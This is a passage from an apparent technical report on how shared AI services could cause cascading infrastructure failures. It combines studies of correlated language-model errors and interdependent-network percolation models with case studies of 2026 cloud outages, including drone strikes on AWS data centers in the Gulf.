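Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer could run the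 same check on two suppliers' products to see whether the suppliers are really separate.

Later studies also find that models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model at 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. I would discount that comparison somewhat, because errors on a yes-or-no event are all measured against the same outcome, which by itself makes them correlate. The human figure also comes from other work, which may not have used comparable questions.

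The evidence conflicts on whether better models will fix this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their set had more distinct failures. Kim's group measured choices among a few fixed options, while Nogueira's measured failed tests of a program. Most of the models both groups tested are well behind those in use in October 2026.

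Measurement is also improving. Most comparisons use one answer per model, which doesn't separate stable errors from chance ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, then counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. It compares this with the agreement among the remaining models on the same question, so that two models don't look alike just because a question has one very tempting wrong option.

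### From the same wrong answer to the same moment

None of these studies measured outages, and Ron and colleagues say theirs does not cover runtime failures such as a lost network connection. An AI model that gives a wrong answer is still running. In the cascade model, that answer makes a substation fail only if it causes the substation to stop, for example by opening the wrong switch. The high agreement rates also apply only to cases in which both AI models are wrong, so they do not show how often both are wrong.

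The Colombian test gives one such figure. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on the other 1.6%. If fifteen models had each independently been wrong half the time, they would all have been wrong on only 0.003%. Joint failure is therefore far more common than it would be if the models failed independently, even if the answer key was wrong on a few of those questions.

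A wrong answer becomes a simultaneous failure only if many operators send similar inputs at about the same time. On most days they do not. A freight planner and a fraud filter, for example, send different inputs, so one bad answer stays local. But during a heat wave unlike any in the models' training data, every grid operator in the region requests a forecast for the same unfamiliar conditions. The studies matter for D mainly on days like that.

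For ordinary outages, the shared host and login system matter more than shared errors. Two unrelated models in the same data center both stop when it loses power. A modeler should therefore keep separate distributions of D for instances that stop answering and for instances that answer wrongly, and use the language-model studies only for the wrong answers.

Knight and Leveson describe two uses of paired programs that suggest a more modest role for a second model. The Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. If they disagreed, the system disconnected and the aircraft landed using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the results differed. Neither design determines which program is right. The same rule for two AI models would pass a decision to staff whenever they disagree, but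 it would miss every error that both make.

### Does uniformity also make repair faster?

Defenders of a uniform layer can reply that it is easier to repair, because one team can find a fault and send the same fix to every instance. With ten different systems, engineers have to learn ten sets of faults, and a fix for one system doesn't help the other nine.

The cascade depends first on the size of the initial damage and only then on how long it lasts. Ten different systems that each serve a tenth of the nodes and fail separately once a year cause the same average loss of service as one uniform system that fails once a year, if repairs take equally long. In the running example, each of the ten small failures leaves about 83% of every infrastructure working, while the single large one leaves nothing working. Repairing the uniform system ten times faster would shorten the outage but would not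 prevent the collapse if dependent nodes stop immediately.

Faster repair helps if the nodes can work for a while without the AI layer. Suppose they can do so for two hours and repair times follow an exponential distribution. With an average repair time of four hours, 61% of outages last longer than two hours. With an average of one hour, 14% do. If a uniform layer really did recover four times faster, it would prevent about three quarters of the collapses, which is a serious argument in its favor.

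Real recoveries support it only in part. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand over several days. Facebook's engineers, who had lost their usual repair tools, needed about six hours in October 2021. Both repairs were slow because the fault had cut off the usual way to deliver a fix. An AI provider with its instances in a few data centers is better placed than CrowdStrike was, because it can restore an earlier version centrally as long as its own control system works. That system may fail too if it runs on the same login service as the instances.

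Repairing the AI layer is also only the first step if the grid has collapsed with it, because of the restart deadlock. Customers then wait at least as long as the provider takes to recover.

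## Adding a second provider and nodes that can run alone

Customers can avoid some of that waiting by signing up with a second AI provider or by keeping some sites able to work without AI.

### Nodes that fail only when every support has failed

In the equations so far, a node that needs the AI layer has one AI partner. Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, let a node have several supports in the other network. The node stops only if all of them fail or if it loses its connection to its own network. Shao and colleagues place the supports at random, with an average of c per node, so the chance that a node has no working support is e^(−cP), where P is the working share of the other network. If the first of two random networks loses a fraction 1 − p of its nodes, the working shares are

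A = p(1 − e^(−cB))(1 − e^(−kA))

B = (1 − e^(−cA))(1 − e^(−kB)).

With k = 4 and c = 4, the threshold is about 0.43, so the first network can lose 57% of its nodes before both networks collapse. It could lose 75% if it stood alone, 39% if each node had one partner under the no-feedback condition, and none if each node had one randomly placed partner. Simulations with a million nodes per network agree with the formula. Adding supports lowers the threshold toward 1/k, but the collapse stays abrupt for any finite number of supports.

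An average of two providers per node gives less protection than two providers at every node. With an average of two (c = 2), about 14% of nodes have no provider even before any damage. If 60% of the providers are working, 70% of nodes have at least one working provider, compared with 84% when every node has exactly two. A modeler should therefore count providers node by node.

### Two providers in the star

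In *Percolation of a general network of networks*, Gao and colleagues show where multiple supports enter the general equations. In the star with feedback, suppose each dependent node has v providers with separate sites, and every provider suffers the same initial damage. The equation for the AI layer stays as it was, with A now the working share of each provider. The equation for an infrastructure becomes

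B = (1 − e^(−kB)) · (1 − q(1 − A)^v),

because a dependent node loses support only if all v of its AI partners fail.

The simplest example is a hub that needs nothing back, with q = 1 and 60% of each provider surviving. With one provider, 60% of the dependent nodes keep their support. With two independent providers, both fail for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the nodes, and 84% keep support. Now let f be the share of each provider that fails, and let β be the share of one provider's failures that also stop the other. In the remaining cases the second provider has its ordinary chance of failing. The share of nodes that keep support is then

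1 − f(β + (1 − β)f).

With f = 0.4 and β = 0.5, this is 72%. These figures and the fragmentation results in the last column for k = 5 are derived here.

| Arrangement | Nodes with a working provider | Nodes still working after fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 60% | 56% |
| Two providers that share half their failures | 72% | 70% |
| Two independent providers | 84% | 83% |

A second provider helps more when the AI sites also need the infrastructures. In the running example with feedback and q = s = 0.5, if a single provider loses 20% of its sites, the cascade leaves 12% of the AI layer and 52% of each infrastructure working. If two independent providers each lose 20% of their sites, it leaves 69% of the providers' sites and 94% of each infrastructure working.

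The threshold improves much less, from 0.73 to 0.68, and the decline is no longer smooth. As the system crosses below 0.68, the working share of each provider's sites drops from 22% to zero, and the working share of each infrastructure drops from 67% to 45%. Two providers keep service good over a wider range of damage, but operators get less warning before it fails. Both providers also draw power from the same grid, so a blackout affects both.

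### How separate two AI providers are

Overlap matters even more for complete outages. Suppose two providers each have a complete outage once every two years, lasting four hours on average. If the outages were independent, they would overlap about once in 4,400 years. If only 5% of each provider's outages had a cause that stops both, a joint outage would occur about once in 40 years. The value of a second provider therefore depends almost entirely on β. Nobody publishes β for AI providers, and market data show only where the overlaps could be.

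A buyer has many models to choose from. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The cloud and chip markets that these models depend on are far more concentrated. According to the brief, three companies held 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

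AI developers often rent computing from the big cloud companies, and some have also taken investment from them. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a 2025 OECD background note, cites Amazon's additional $4 billion investment in the AI developer Anthropic, which named Amazon Web Services (AWS) its primary training partner. The note also lists alternatives to the big cloud companies, such as Oracle, which has a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, and smaller firms that rent out only AI computing.

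The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, identified Microsoft and AWS as the country's two largest cloud providers. Each has up to about 40% of customer spending, according to Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing*. If two AI vendors chose hosts independently in those proportions, they would choose the same company about a third of the time. This isn't a direct estimate of β, because two vendors in different regions of one cloud share only the failures that affect the whole company. Two models that a utility buys through one cloud company's marketplace share more points of failure, including the login and the billing account.

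**Chips.** The OECD note reports that the leadership of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. The preceding step in production is even more concentrated, since one Dutch company, ASML, supplies every maker of these chips with the machines that print the circuits. If a factory stopped, chips already running would keep working, but repairs and new capacity would be limited over months. A flaw in widely used chip software, by contrast, could take effect within hours. Two providers with different chip designs, such as Nvidia's and Google's, would probably not share that flaw, even if both designs use TSMC's technology.

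According to the OECD note, large technology companies' share of used submarine cable capacity rose from less than 10% before 2012 to 69% by 2021. Two providers that serve customers from another continent may therefore send traffic through the same cable. A customer with only one local carrier loses both providers if that carrier fails.

A single export order could cover two providers in the same jurisdiction, even if they share no equipment. On July 7, 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the European Union's financial system, warned that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the Union creates strategic dependency and geopolitical risks, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*. Lipczynski's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* describes how customers of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models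 lost access because of an outside decision rather than a technical fault. Lipczynski works for a company that sells support services and doesn't say how many customers lost a critical function, so the case shows only that access can be lost this way.

The studies of model errors found that even two fully separate providers may give the same wrong answer, so a second provider protects better against outages than against mistakes.

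### Whether the switch works in time

The multiple-support model assumes that a node switches to its second support instantly and that the support can carry the extra load. Real providers have a limited number of chips. In the example with 60% survival, the two independent providers together have 60% of their capacity left. They can serve 84% of the nodes only if they normally use no more than 71% of their capacity. If they normally use 90%, they can serve only two thirds of the nodes, not much better than a single provider.

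A complete failure of one of two equal providers is harder still. If each normally runs at 80% of capacity, the survivor has room for only a quarter of the other's customers. It needs a rule for whom to serve first, because accepting everyone would slow the service for its existing customers too. To be able to take all of them, each provider would have to keep half of its expensive chips idle, which few companies want to do. They also can't add many chips during an emergency, since the OECD brief lists long development times and inelastic supply among the features of the chip market. A control-room operator with a backup contract should therefore ask whether the contract reserves capacity or only gives permission to send requests.

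Software also delays a change of provider. An operator may have designed its instructions, data formats and tests for one model, and another model may return numbers in a different unit or refuse requests that the first accepted. A grid operator would want to test the second model on past storms before letting it propose switching actions, and those tests take weeks. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report of the ESRB's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn of significant costs for firms that need to leave a provider in distress, for example after a software glitch or a ransomware attack. They add that people quickly abandon algorithms after an error, which could make a replacement harder to introduce.

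Both problems fit into the formula through h, the share of nodes whose switch succeeds before they stop:

share supported = 1 − f + h(1 − β)f(1 − f).

With independent providers, f = 0.4 and h = 0.5, the result is again 72%. A switch that works half the time lowers the share as much as it would fall if the providers had half their failures in common. With both problems, the share falls to 66%, and the second provider adds only six percentage points. An operator can keep h close to 1 by sending both providers the same requests every day and comparing the answers, but it then pays for both all the time.

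On March 31, 2026, the UK's CMA accepted non-binding commitments from Microsoft and Amazon on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026). It declined to open investigations that could have led to binding rules for the two companies' cloud services, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) explains. Lower egress fees make it cheaper to keep a copy of the data with a second host, but they don't make a program tuned to one model work with another.

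### Nodes that need no AI

An autonomous node keeps working when the other network it is coupled to fails. Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011), in *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, give the examples of a power station with an alternative communication system and a communication server with its own power supply. With a shared AI layer, an autonomous substation would have protection settings stored on site, conventional control software and enough trained staff to switch it by hand in a general outage. An autonomous payment site could release small transfers under fixed rules and hold large ones for staff. Neither site would be autonomous if its fallback program logged in through the AI provider's host.

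For two random networks with k = 4, Schneider and colleagues find that about 40% of the nodes must be autonomous to turn the abrupt collapse into a gradual decline, if those nodes are chosen at random. The running example without feedback gives the same figure, since its critical reliance with four infrastructures was 0.60. Choosing the nodes with the most links cuts the requirement to about 10%. When 10% of the nodes are autonomous, choosing the best-connected ones in both networks also raises the tolerable loss from about 45% of one network's nodes to about 65%.

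Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing which nodes to decouple by betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node. In random networks, this gives almost the same result as choosing the nodes with the most links, but it works better in networks made of separate regions with few connections between them. A substation on the only line between two regions may have few links and still be essential. In their test on Italy's power grid, with 310 nodes and 39 communication servers, decoupling the four servers with the highest betweenness made the system clearly more robust when 14 servers failed at random.

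When the initial damage hits network A, protecting pairs whose B-node has many links helps a lot. Protecting pairs whose A-node has many links helps hardly more than choosing pairs at random, since the damage can remove that node anyway. If a failure starts in the AI layer, operators should therefore choose which substations to make autonomous by their role in the grid rather than by the size of the AI site that serves them.

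A gradual decline can still end very low. If the AI layer disappears completely and every non-autonomous substation needs it, the working share of the grid cannot exceed the autonomous share. With k = 5 and a random 10% of substations autonomous, the grid fails the condition k(1 − q) > 1 and nothing works. If the best-connected 10% are autonomous instead, about 7% of the grid still works, by this report's own calculation. Choosing the best-connected substations therefore lowers the autonomous share needed to avoid a sudden collapse from 40% to 10%, but a society that needs most of its substations working must still make most of them autonomous.

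*Triple point induced by targeted autonomization on interdependent scale free networks* (2013) describes an earlier finding about networks with a few very large hubs. When autonomous nodes are chosen at random, these networks can abruptly lose much of their working part without collapsing completely, because the autonomous nodes sustain the hubs.

### Reinforced nodes

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, instead drop the assumption that all nodes outside the giant component have failed. A reinforced node keeps itself and the fragment around it running after the main network has broken up. Examples are a neighborhood with its own generator and an internet site that can switch to a satellite link when its fiber is cut.

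Let ρ be the fraction of reinforced nodes in each of n fully dependent random networks. A node now fails to connect only if it is not reinforced and has no link to a working part, so the formula for columns becomes

P = p(1 − (1 − ρ)e^(−kP))ⁿ.

The touching condition that located the jump, e^y = 1 + ny, becomes e^y = (1 − ρ)(1 + ny). The ratio e^y/(1 + ny) has its lowest value at y = 1 − 1/n. If 1 − ρ is below that value, the condition has no solution and no jump can occur. The smallest sufficient fraction is therefore

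ρ* = 1 − e^(1 − 1/n)/n,

which is the result that Yuan and colleagues give. It does not depend on k.

For two networks ρ* is 17.6%, for three it is 35%, and for the five in the running example it is 55%, so a small share of reinforced nodes is enough for a pair but not for a hub with four infrastructures. With 56% of the nodes in every network reinforced and k = 5, losing 30% of the AI sites leaves 64% of each network working. In the original model, the same loss leaves nothing working.

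When the networks depend on each other only partially, a smaller share of nodes needs reinforcing. For two networks with k = 5 and q = 0.8, the paper's formula gives about 6%. Yuan and colleagues also coupled a map of the US power grid to an artificial network with large hubs, because they lacked data on the real second network. At q = 0.65, reinforcing about 2% of the nodes removed the abrupt transition. The researchers note that the test leaves out overloads.

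Reinforcement does not remove a dependency link. A substation with a generator still stops when its AI partner fails if it cannot operate without that partner. If the whole AI layer fails under full dependence, p = 0 and the formula gives P = 0 for any ρ. A local generator and the ability to work without AI protect against different failures, and a substation with both is protected against both.

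### Costs and gaps of the two measures

A second provider costs money at every dependent site, in contracts, testing and reserved capacity. Equipping a node to run alone costs money only at that node, but it requires staff and drills every year. Schneider and colleagues note that rewiring an existing network is slow and expensive, so creating autonomous nodes may be more economical. Neither they nor Yuan and colleagues estimate the cost of any measure, and no public source compares the costs of the two options for AI.

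The formulas at least allow a comparison between adding a second provider and making nodes autonomous. In the example where 40% of a single provider fails, making 60% of the nodes autonomous would keep 84% of nodes supported, the same as adding a second independent provider. If the two providers share half their failures, making 30% of the nodes autonomous would match the benefit of the second provider.

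| Event | Second provider | Autonomous nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update at one provider | Helps, if the switch works and there is capacity | Help |
| Failure of a shared host or login service | Does not help | Help, if the fallback does not use it |
| Order that covers both providers | Does not help | Help |
| Same wrong answer from both models | Does not help | Help only if the site does not act on the answer |
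| Outage of several weeks | Helps | Help less as staff tire and backlogs grow |
| Grid failure with AI working | Does not help | Do not help without local power |

The difference between adding a provider and making nodes autonomous is largest when the AI layer fails completely. Then (1 − A)^v is 1 for any number of providers, and each infrastructure returns to the condition k(1 − q) > 1. Only autonomy changes q. In the high case for the grid of 1,000 substations, 60 of the 150 automatically switched sites had no working fallback. Making those 60 autonomous would lower q from 0.13 to 0.07, while adding a second AI provider at all 150 would leave q at 0.13 in any event that stops both providers.

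## Putting the networks on a map: distance and clustered data centers

In the random networks of the earlier calculations, a substation is as likely to have a line to the far end of the country as to the next town. Real power lines, railways and cables mostly join nearby places, which changes how much damage a network can take and how it fails. Physicists usually represent such a network as a square lattice, like graph paper with a node at each crossing and links only to the four nearest neighbors. Real networks are less regular, but Bashan and colleagues argue that all networks laid out in space with links of a typical length behave alike near their thresholds, so a lattice captures the main features.

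A lone lattice with four links per node breaks up at p = 0.593, after random failures have removed 41% of its nodes. A random network with the same number of links per node lasts until 75% are gone. The lattice breaks up sooner because a node's neighbors lead back to many of the same nodes, while in a random network they lead mostly to new ones. The lattice also has no long links to bypass a damaged area.

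This lowers how much an infrastructure can safely rely on AI. If the whole AI layer stops, 1 − q must still exceed the grid's threshold, so the limit on q is 0.75 for a random network with four links per node and about 0.41 for a lattice. At q = 0.5, the random network would keep 40% of its nodes working and the lattice none. Real power grids average about three links per node (Berezin, Bashan and colleagues, 2013, *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*), so their limit may be lower still. The high case for the grid of 1,000 substations, q = 0.13, is far below all of these limits.

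### Why a small dependence can cause a sudden collapse

Bashan and colleagues coupled two lattices of 4,000 by 4,000 nodes. A fraction q of the nodes in each lattice depended on nodes anywhere in the other, under the no-feedback condition, and the initial damage hit both lattices. The lattices collapsed abruptly at every q above zero, whereas two random networks with k = 4 decline smoothly when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.5, the random networks shrink to nothing before they fail, but the lattices collapse while about half of their nodes are still working.

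When a lone random network is just above its threshold, its working share is proportional to the remaining distance to the threshold, p − p_c, so cutting that distance to a tenth also cuts the working share to a tenth. In a lattice, the working share is proportional to (p − p_c)^(5/36). Because this exponent is so small, the same cut in distance reduces the working share by only 27%. The lattice therefore stays largely intact until it is extremely close to the threshold, then loses the rest within a tiny range of p. On a graph of working share against p, the curve becomes vertical at the threshold.

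Suppose a few more nodes fail in lattice A. The steeper A's curve is at that point, the more nodes A loses in total. A fraction q of those losses passes to B, which magnifies them in the same way and sends a fraction q back. If A gets back more damage than it sent, the damage grows with every round. In a random network the curve has a limited slope, so for a small enough q the returning damage is always smaller. The slope has no limit in a lattice, so however small q is, the lattice reaches a point before its threshold where the returning damage is larger, and it collapses from there.

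Bashan and colleagues write the condition as p²·q·g′(x) = 1, where g′(x) is the slope of g(x), a surviving node's chance of being connected. Solving it for q = 0.1, with the 5/36 law for g(x), gives a collapse from roughly 40% of nodes working to zero.

Any q above zero is enough to cause a vertical drop only in very large lattices. In a lattice of 1,000 nodes, random variation spreads the drop over several percentage points of damage. This limits how steep the drop can be, and a very small q may do no harm. In a model of a regional grid, the critical q should therefore be lower than in random networks, but not necessarily zero.

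Bashan and colleagues also placed one lattice at the center of a star and damaged all the lattices equally. The center collapsed first, because it depends on all the others, and it did so abruptly for every q. When there were few outer lattices, they collapsed with it, but when there were many, they lost some of their nodes in one step and kept working. They survived because a center with many partners fails after less damage, when the outer lattices are still in good condition. An outer lattice survives the loss of the center if p(1 − q) is above 0.593. With q = 0.2, p must be above 0.74 when the center fails.

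*Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues, 2014) damages only the center network, which is closer to a failure of the AI layer. Solving its equations for five fully dependent lattices gives a threshold of about 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 of the running example. But the drop is larger, because about 69% of each lattice still works just before the collapse, compared with 53% in the random networks.

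### Dependency length

In those results, a node's partner can be anywhere. The dependency length, r, is the maximum distance between partners, measured in spacings between neighboring nodes. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) varied r for two fully dependent lattices and damaged one of them at random.

| Dependency length r | Threshold p_c | Tolerable loss in one lattice | How the lattices fail |
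|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partner in the same place) | 0.593 | 41% | gradually |
| about 8 | 0.738 | 26% | change from gradual to abrupt |
| unlimited | 0.683 | 32% | abruptly, from 60% working |

At r = 0 the two lattices always break in the same places, so neither causes further damage in the other and the pair behaves like a single lattice. As r grows, the threshold rises linearly until r is about eight, then slowly falls. The most dangerous distance is therefore intermediate and far smaller than the system.

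Li and colleagues trace this to the edge of a hole. Suppose all the nodes in one part of lattice A have failed, leaving a hole with a straight edge. A node of lattice B at the edge has half of its possible partners inside the hole, so it has a 50% chance of having lost its partner. That chance shrinks with distance from the edge and reaches zero r units away, so B loses nodes in a strip along the edge. In part of this strip, fewer than 59.3% of the nodes survive. If that part is wider than the typical cluster of surviving nodes, the clusters there break off, the hole grows, and the same thing happens at the new edge.

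For two lattices with no other damage, the critical strip is 0.185r wide, and clusters at half density are about 7.6 units across. With r = 50, the strip is 9 units wide, so the hole spreads. With r = 20, it is under 4 units wide, so the clusters span it and the hole does not spread. The switch between these outcomes occurs at r = 41 according to the formula and at about r = 38 in the simulations. Above that length, damage would spread from a straight edge through a lattice that had lost nothing else.

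Random damage can create the first hole. In a simulation with r = 20 and p = 0.70, a patch about as wide as r happened to lose more nodes than average and fell apart, and its edge then spread across both lattices. If r is very small, many natural holes are already larger than r. They begin to grow at the same time but can stop at any stage, so the decline is gradual.

Adding networks makes short dependency links dangerous too. Shekhtman and colleagues found that the critical length falls from eight units for two fully dependent lattices to one unit for eleven, whether the lattices form a star or a line. At that length, depending on an adjacent node is enough to cause abrupt collapse. With two lattices and lower q, the critical length is above eight. But in a loop where each of three lattices depends on the other two, the system collapses at high q even when links are only one unit long. Power,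 communications and an AI layer form such a loop if all three need one another.

### A hole of fixed size

Berezin and colleagues studied initial damage in the form of a hole, such as an earthquake or a bomb might cause. They removed all the nodes within a chosen radius from one of two lattices whose partner nodes lay within a distance r of each other. They had first thinned the lattices to bring the number of links closer to that of real grids. Depending on r and the number of links, the system was stable, unstable or metastable. In the stable condition, no hole spread, whatever its size. In the unstable one, the system collapsed even without a hole. In the metastable one, a hole below a critical radius did not spread, but a larger one spread until nothing worked. The researchers compare the metastable condition to water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a disturbance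 starts the ice.

The critical radius does not depend on the size of the system, because the growth of a hole depends only on conditions near its edge. To illustrate, suppose substations stand 5 kilometers (km) apart, the critical radius is 10 times that distance (50 km), and random failures would have to remove 10% of the substations to cause a collapse.

| Area | Substations | Random failures needed | Substations in the critical hole | Share of all substations |
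|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km × 500 km | 10,000 | 1,000 | 314 | 3.1% |
| 3,000 km × 3,000 km | 360,000 | 36,000 | 314 | 0.09% |

A storm large enough to bring down a province's grid would also bring down a continent's. In a grid of only 1,000 substations, however, a hole that size would take out nearly a third of them, so the damage would not be local and the theorists' distinction is of little use.

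The spacing of the nodes matters as much as the distance in kilometers. The critical length of eight units is 16 km in a city with a substation every 2 km, and 160 km in countryside with one every 20 km. If two sites that depend on each other are 60 km apart, that distance is above the critical length in the city but below it in the countryside.

Links inside each network can have the same effect as long dependency links. *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks* (2017) models networks in which each node's partner is in the same place or close by, and connectivity links reach a limited distance. When the hole left by an attack has the critical size, failures first appear at random within a disc around it, then spread outward to the boundary of the system.

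Evidence from physical systems is thin. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, note that nobody can run controlled tests on real infrastructure. They describe a laboratory substitute made of two superconducting layers, separated by a material that conducts heat but not electricity, so heat from one layer disturbs the other. Each layer alone loses its superconductivity gradually as it warms, but when the two are coupled, both lose it abruptly at the same temperature. The heat coupling corresponds to very long dependency links. Links of intermediate length, at which a hole should spread, had not been tested when the paper was written.

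### Long links to clustered sites

A control room can send its requests to a data center on another continent, so the dependency links from substations, terminals and payment sites to the AI layer can be hundreds or thousands of kilometers long, far above any critical length. Berezin and colleagues note that the spreading hole disappears when links are this long, because the secondary damage no longer gathers around the edge. Destroying a data center would instead disable customers scattered thinly across the whole territory. For an AI layer with distant users, a lattice with dependency links of unlimited length is therefore the better model. It tolerates more damage than a lattice with r of about eight but still fails abruptly.

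Requirements for latency (the delay before an answer arrives) and data residency (where the data must stay) shorten some of the links. Automatic switching at a substation may need an answer within a fraction of a second, and a bank may have to keep its records in its own country. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, advised customers to leave the damaged Gulf regions and pick a new region that suited their latency and data residency needs.

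Data centers draw power from nearby substations, so the links from the power grid to the AI layer are short. Providers also build many data centers close together, so a local blackout can disable a large share of the AI layer and affect customers everywhere.

Suppose one region has 3% of a country's substations but half of its AI capacity, each AI site serves customers across the whole country, and customers cannot switch to another site. A blackout in that region stops q/2 of the substations elsewhere, which is 6.5% at q = 0.13 and 25% at q = 0.5. If q is above about 0.81, fewer than 59.3% of them remain, and a grid laid out like a lattice breaks up across the whole country. If AI capacity were distributed in proportion to substations, the same blackout at q = 0.5 would stop only 1.5% of the substations elsewhere. These figures leave out any later failures, which may follow if the stopped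 substations supply the remaining data centers.

Li and Berezin use a single maximum length for links in both directions, so an AI layer with long links one way and short ones the other needs a simulation. In the simulation, the modeler draws a circle on a map, removes every substation and AI site inside it, then removes the distant nodes that those AI sites served and that have no fallback. The cascade then runs as usual. Repeating this with circles of several sizes at many locations shows which locations matter most.

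The effective number of sites, computed earlier from each site's share of the dependent nodes, needs the same correction. Ten equal sites have an effective number of ten. If five of them stand within one circle, a modeler should count them as one site, and the effective number falls to 3.3.

Northern Virginia is the best-documented cluster. The data centers there that left PJM's grid in July 2026 had been drawing about 4,100 MW for computing of all kinds, so the whole cluster was drawing at least that much. Northern Virginia also hosts US-EAST-1, one of Amazon Web Services' most heavily used regions, which has six availability zones. CNA's *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved* describes a zone as one or more connected data centers designed to operate independently of the region's other zones. Amazon's UAE and Bahrain regions have three zones each, as does Google's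 London region.

### Drone strikes in the UAE and Bahrain

On March 1, 2026, objects hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department then cut power to the site and its generators, according to the company's notice in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Two days later, in a statement reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS reported that drones had directly struck two UAE facilities and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third ran normally, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

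Those problems in the third zone are a dependency effect, and they look like damage around the edge of a hole. The hole did not keep growing by itself. The larger losses that followed came from the continuing conflict, including the disruption of a second zone in April that took the whole Bahrain region offline. In the model's terms, the initial damage grew but there was little cascade, which most closely matches a hole below the critical size, or a stable system.

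Most of the customers who reported failures were near the damaged data centers. B1 TV's *Aplicațiile și serviciile digitale din Emirate, blocate după atacuri* lists the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, the ride-hailing service Careem and the mobile apps of two large banks. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS had caused the banking outages. If it did, the dependency links were short. None of the reported failures was in a power grid.

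Most of the workloads moved, according to AWS, but slowly and with some data lost. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* says that by late March a large number of customers were running their applications from other parts of the world. In a September notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The company gives no numbers. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that anything customers held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones is permanently lost. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand.

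A backup can be too close to the site it replaces, as happened to Kong, a software company whose service helps other companies manage traffic between their programs. Kong's log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), records the first errors on March 1 and a switch from the UAE to Bahrain that restored almost everything about 44 hours later. On April 2, with data centers in Bahrain out as well, Kong announced an outage of unknown length and told customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States. In the two-provider formulas, the UAE and Bahrain would have had a high β in a war and perhaps a low one in an ordinary year, so a modeler should set β by the type of event.

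The log also contains a small example of autonomous nodes. Kong's customers run their own programs to carry their traffic, separately from the central service that configures those programs. The programs kept working throughout, although for a time customers could not change their settings or connect new programs.

An AI service may be easier to move than a bank's database, since every site can hold the same model and a forecast needs little stored data. But the move requires spare chips at the new site and working migration tools. AWS said in March that it was giving priority to restoring the services that let customers copy their data out of the damaged regions.

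### Overheating in Virginia and a cable fault in London

On May 7, 2026, temperatures rose quickly in one AWS data center in Northern Virginia, and the servers lost power. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that the failure affected one of the region's six zones and disrupted core functions at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running AI models, was still impaired after most other services had recovered. AWS moved traffic for most services away from the damaged zone, and the region was largely back to normal the next day.

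This hole was small and did not grow. Assuming six equal zones, AWS would have lost 17% of the region's capacity even if the whole zone had failed, less than the 24% limit in the running example. Recovery took about a day, compared with months in the Gulf, partly because the workloads that moved went only a short distance within the region, to capacity that was already running. In October 2025, a software fault in the same region disrupted thousands of sites around the world, because separate buildings give no protection against a fault in a program they share.

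In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power feed to one of the three zones in Google's London region, and services had problems for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists banks, courts and hospitals among the customers affected. One damaged cable affected organizations across the country because the zone combined a short power link with many longer service links, as described above. If the three zones are equal, losing one removes a third of the region's capacity, more than the running example can tolerate. Customers with copies running in the other two zones would have lost much less, so a modeler needs to know how many zones each customer uses as well as how many the provider has.

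## Adding time: batteries, generators and grace periods

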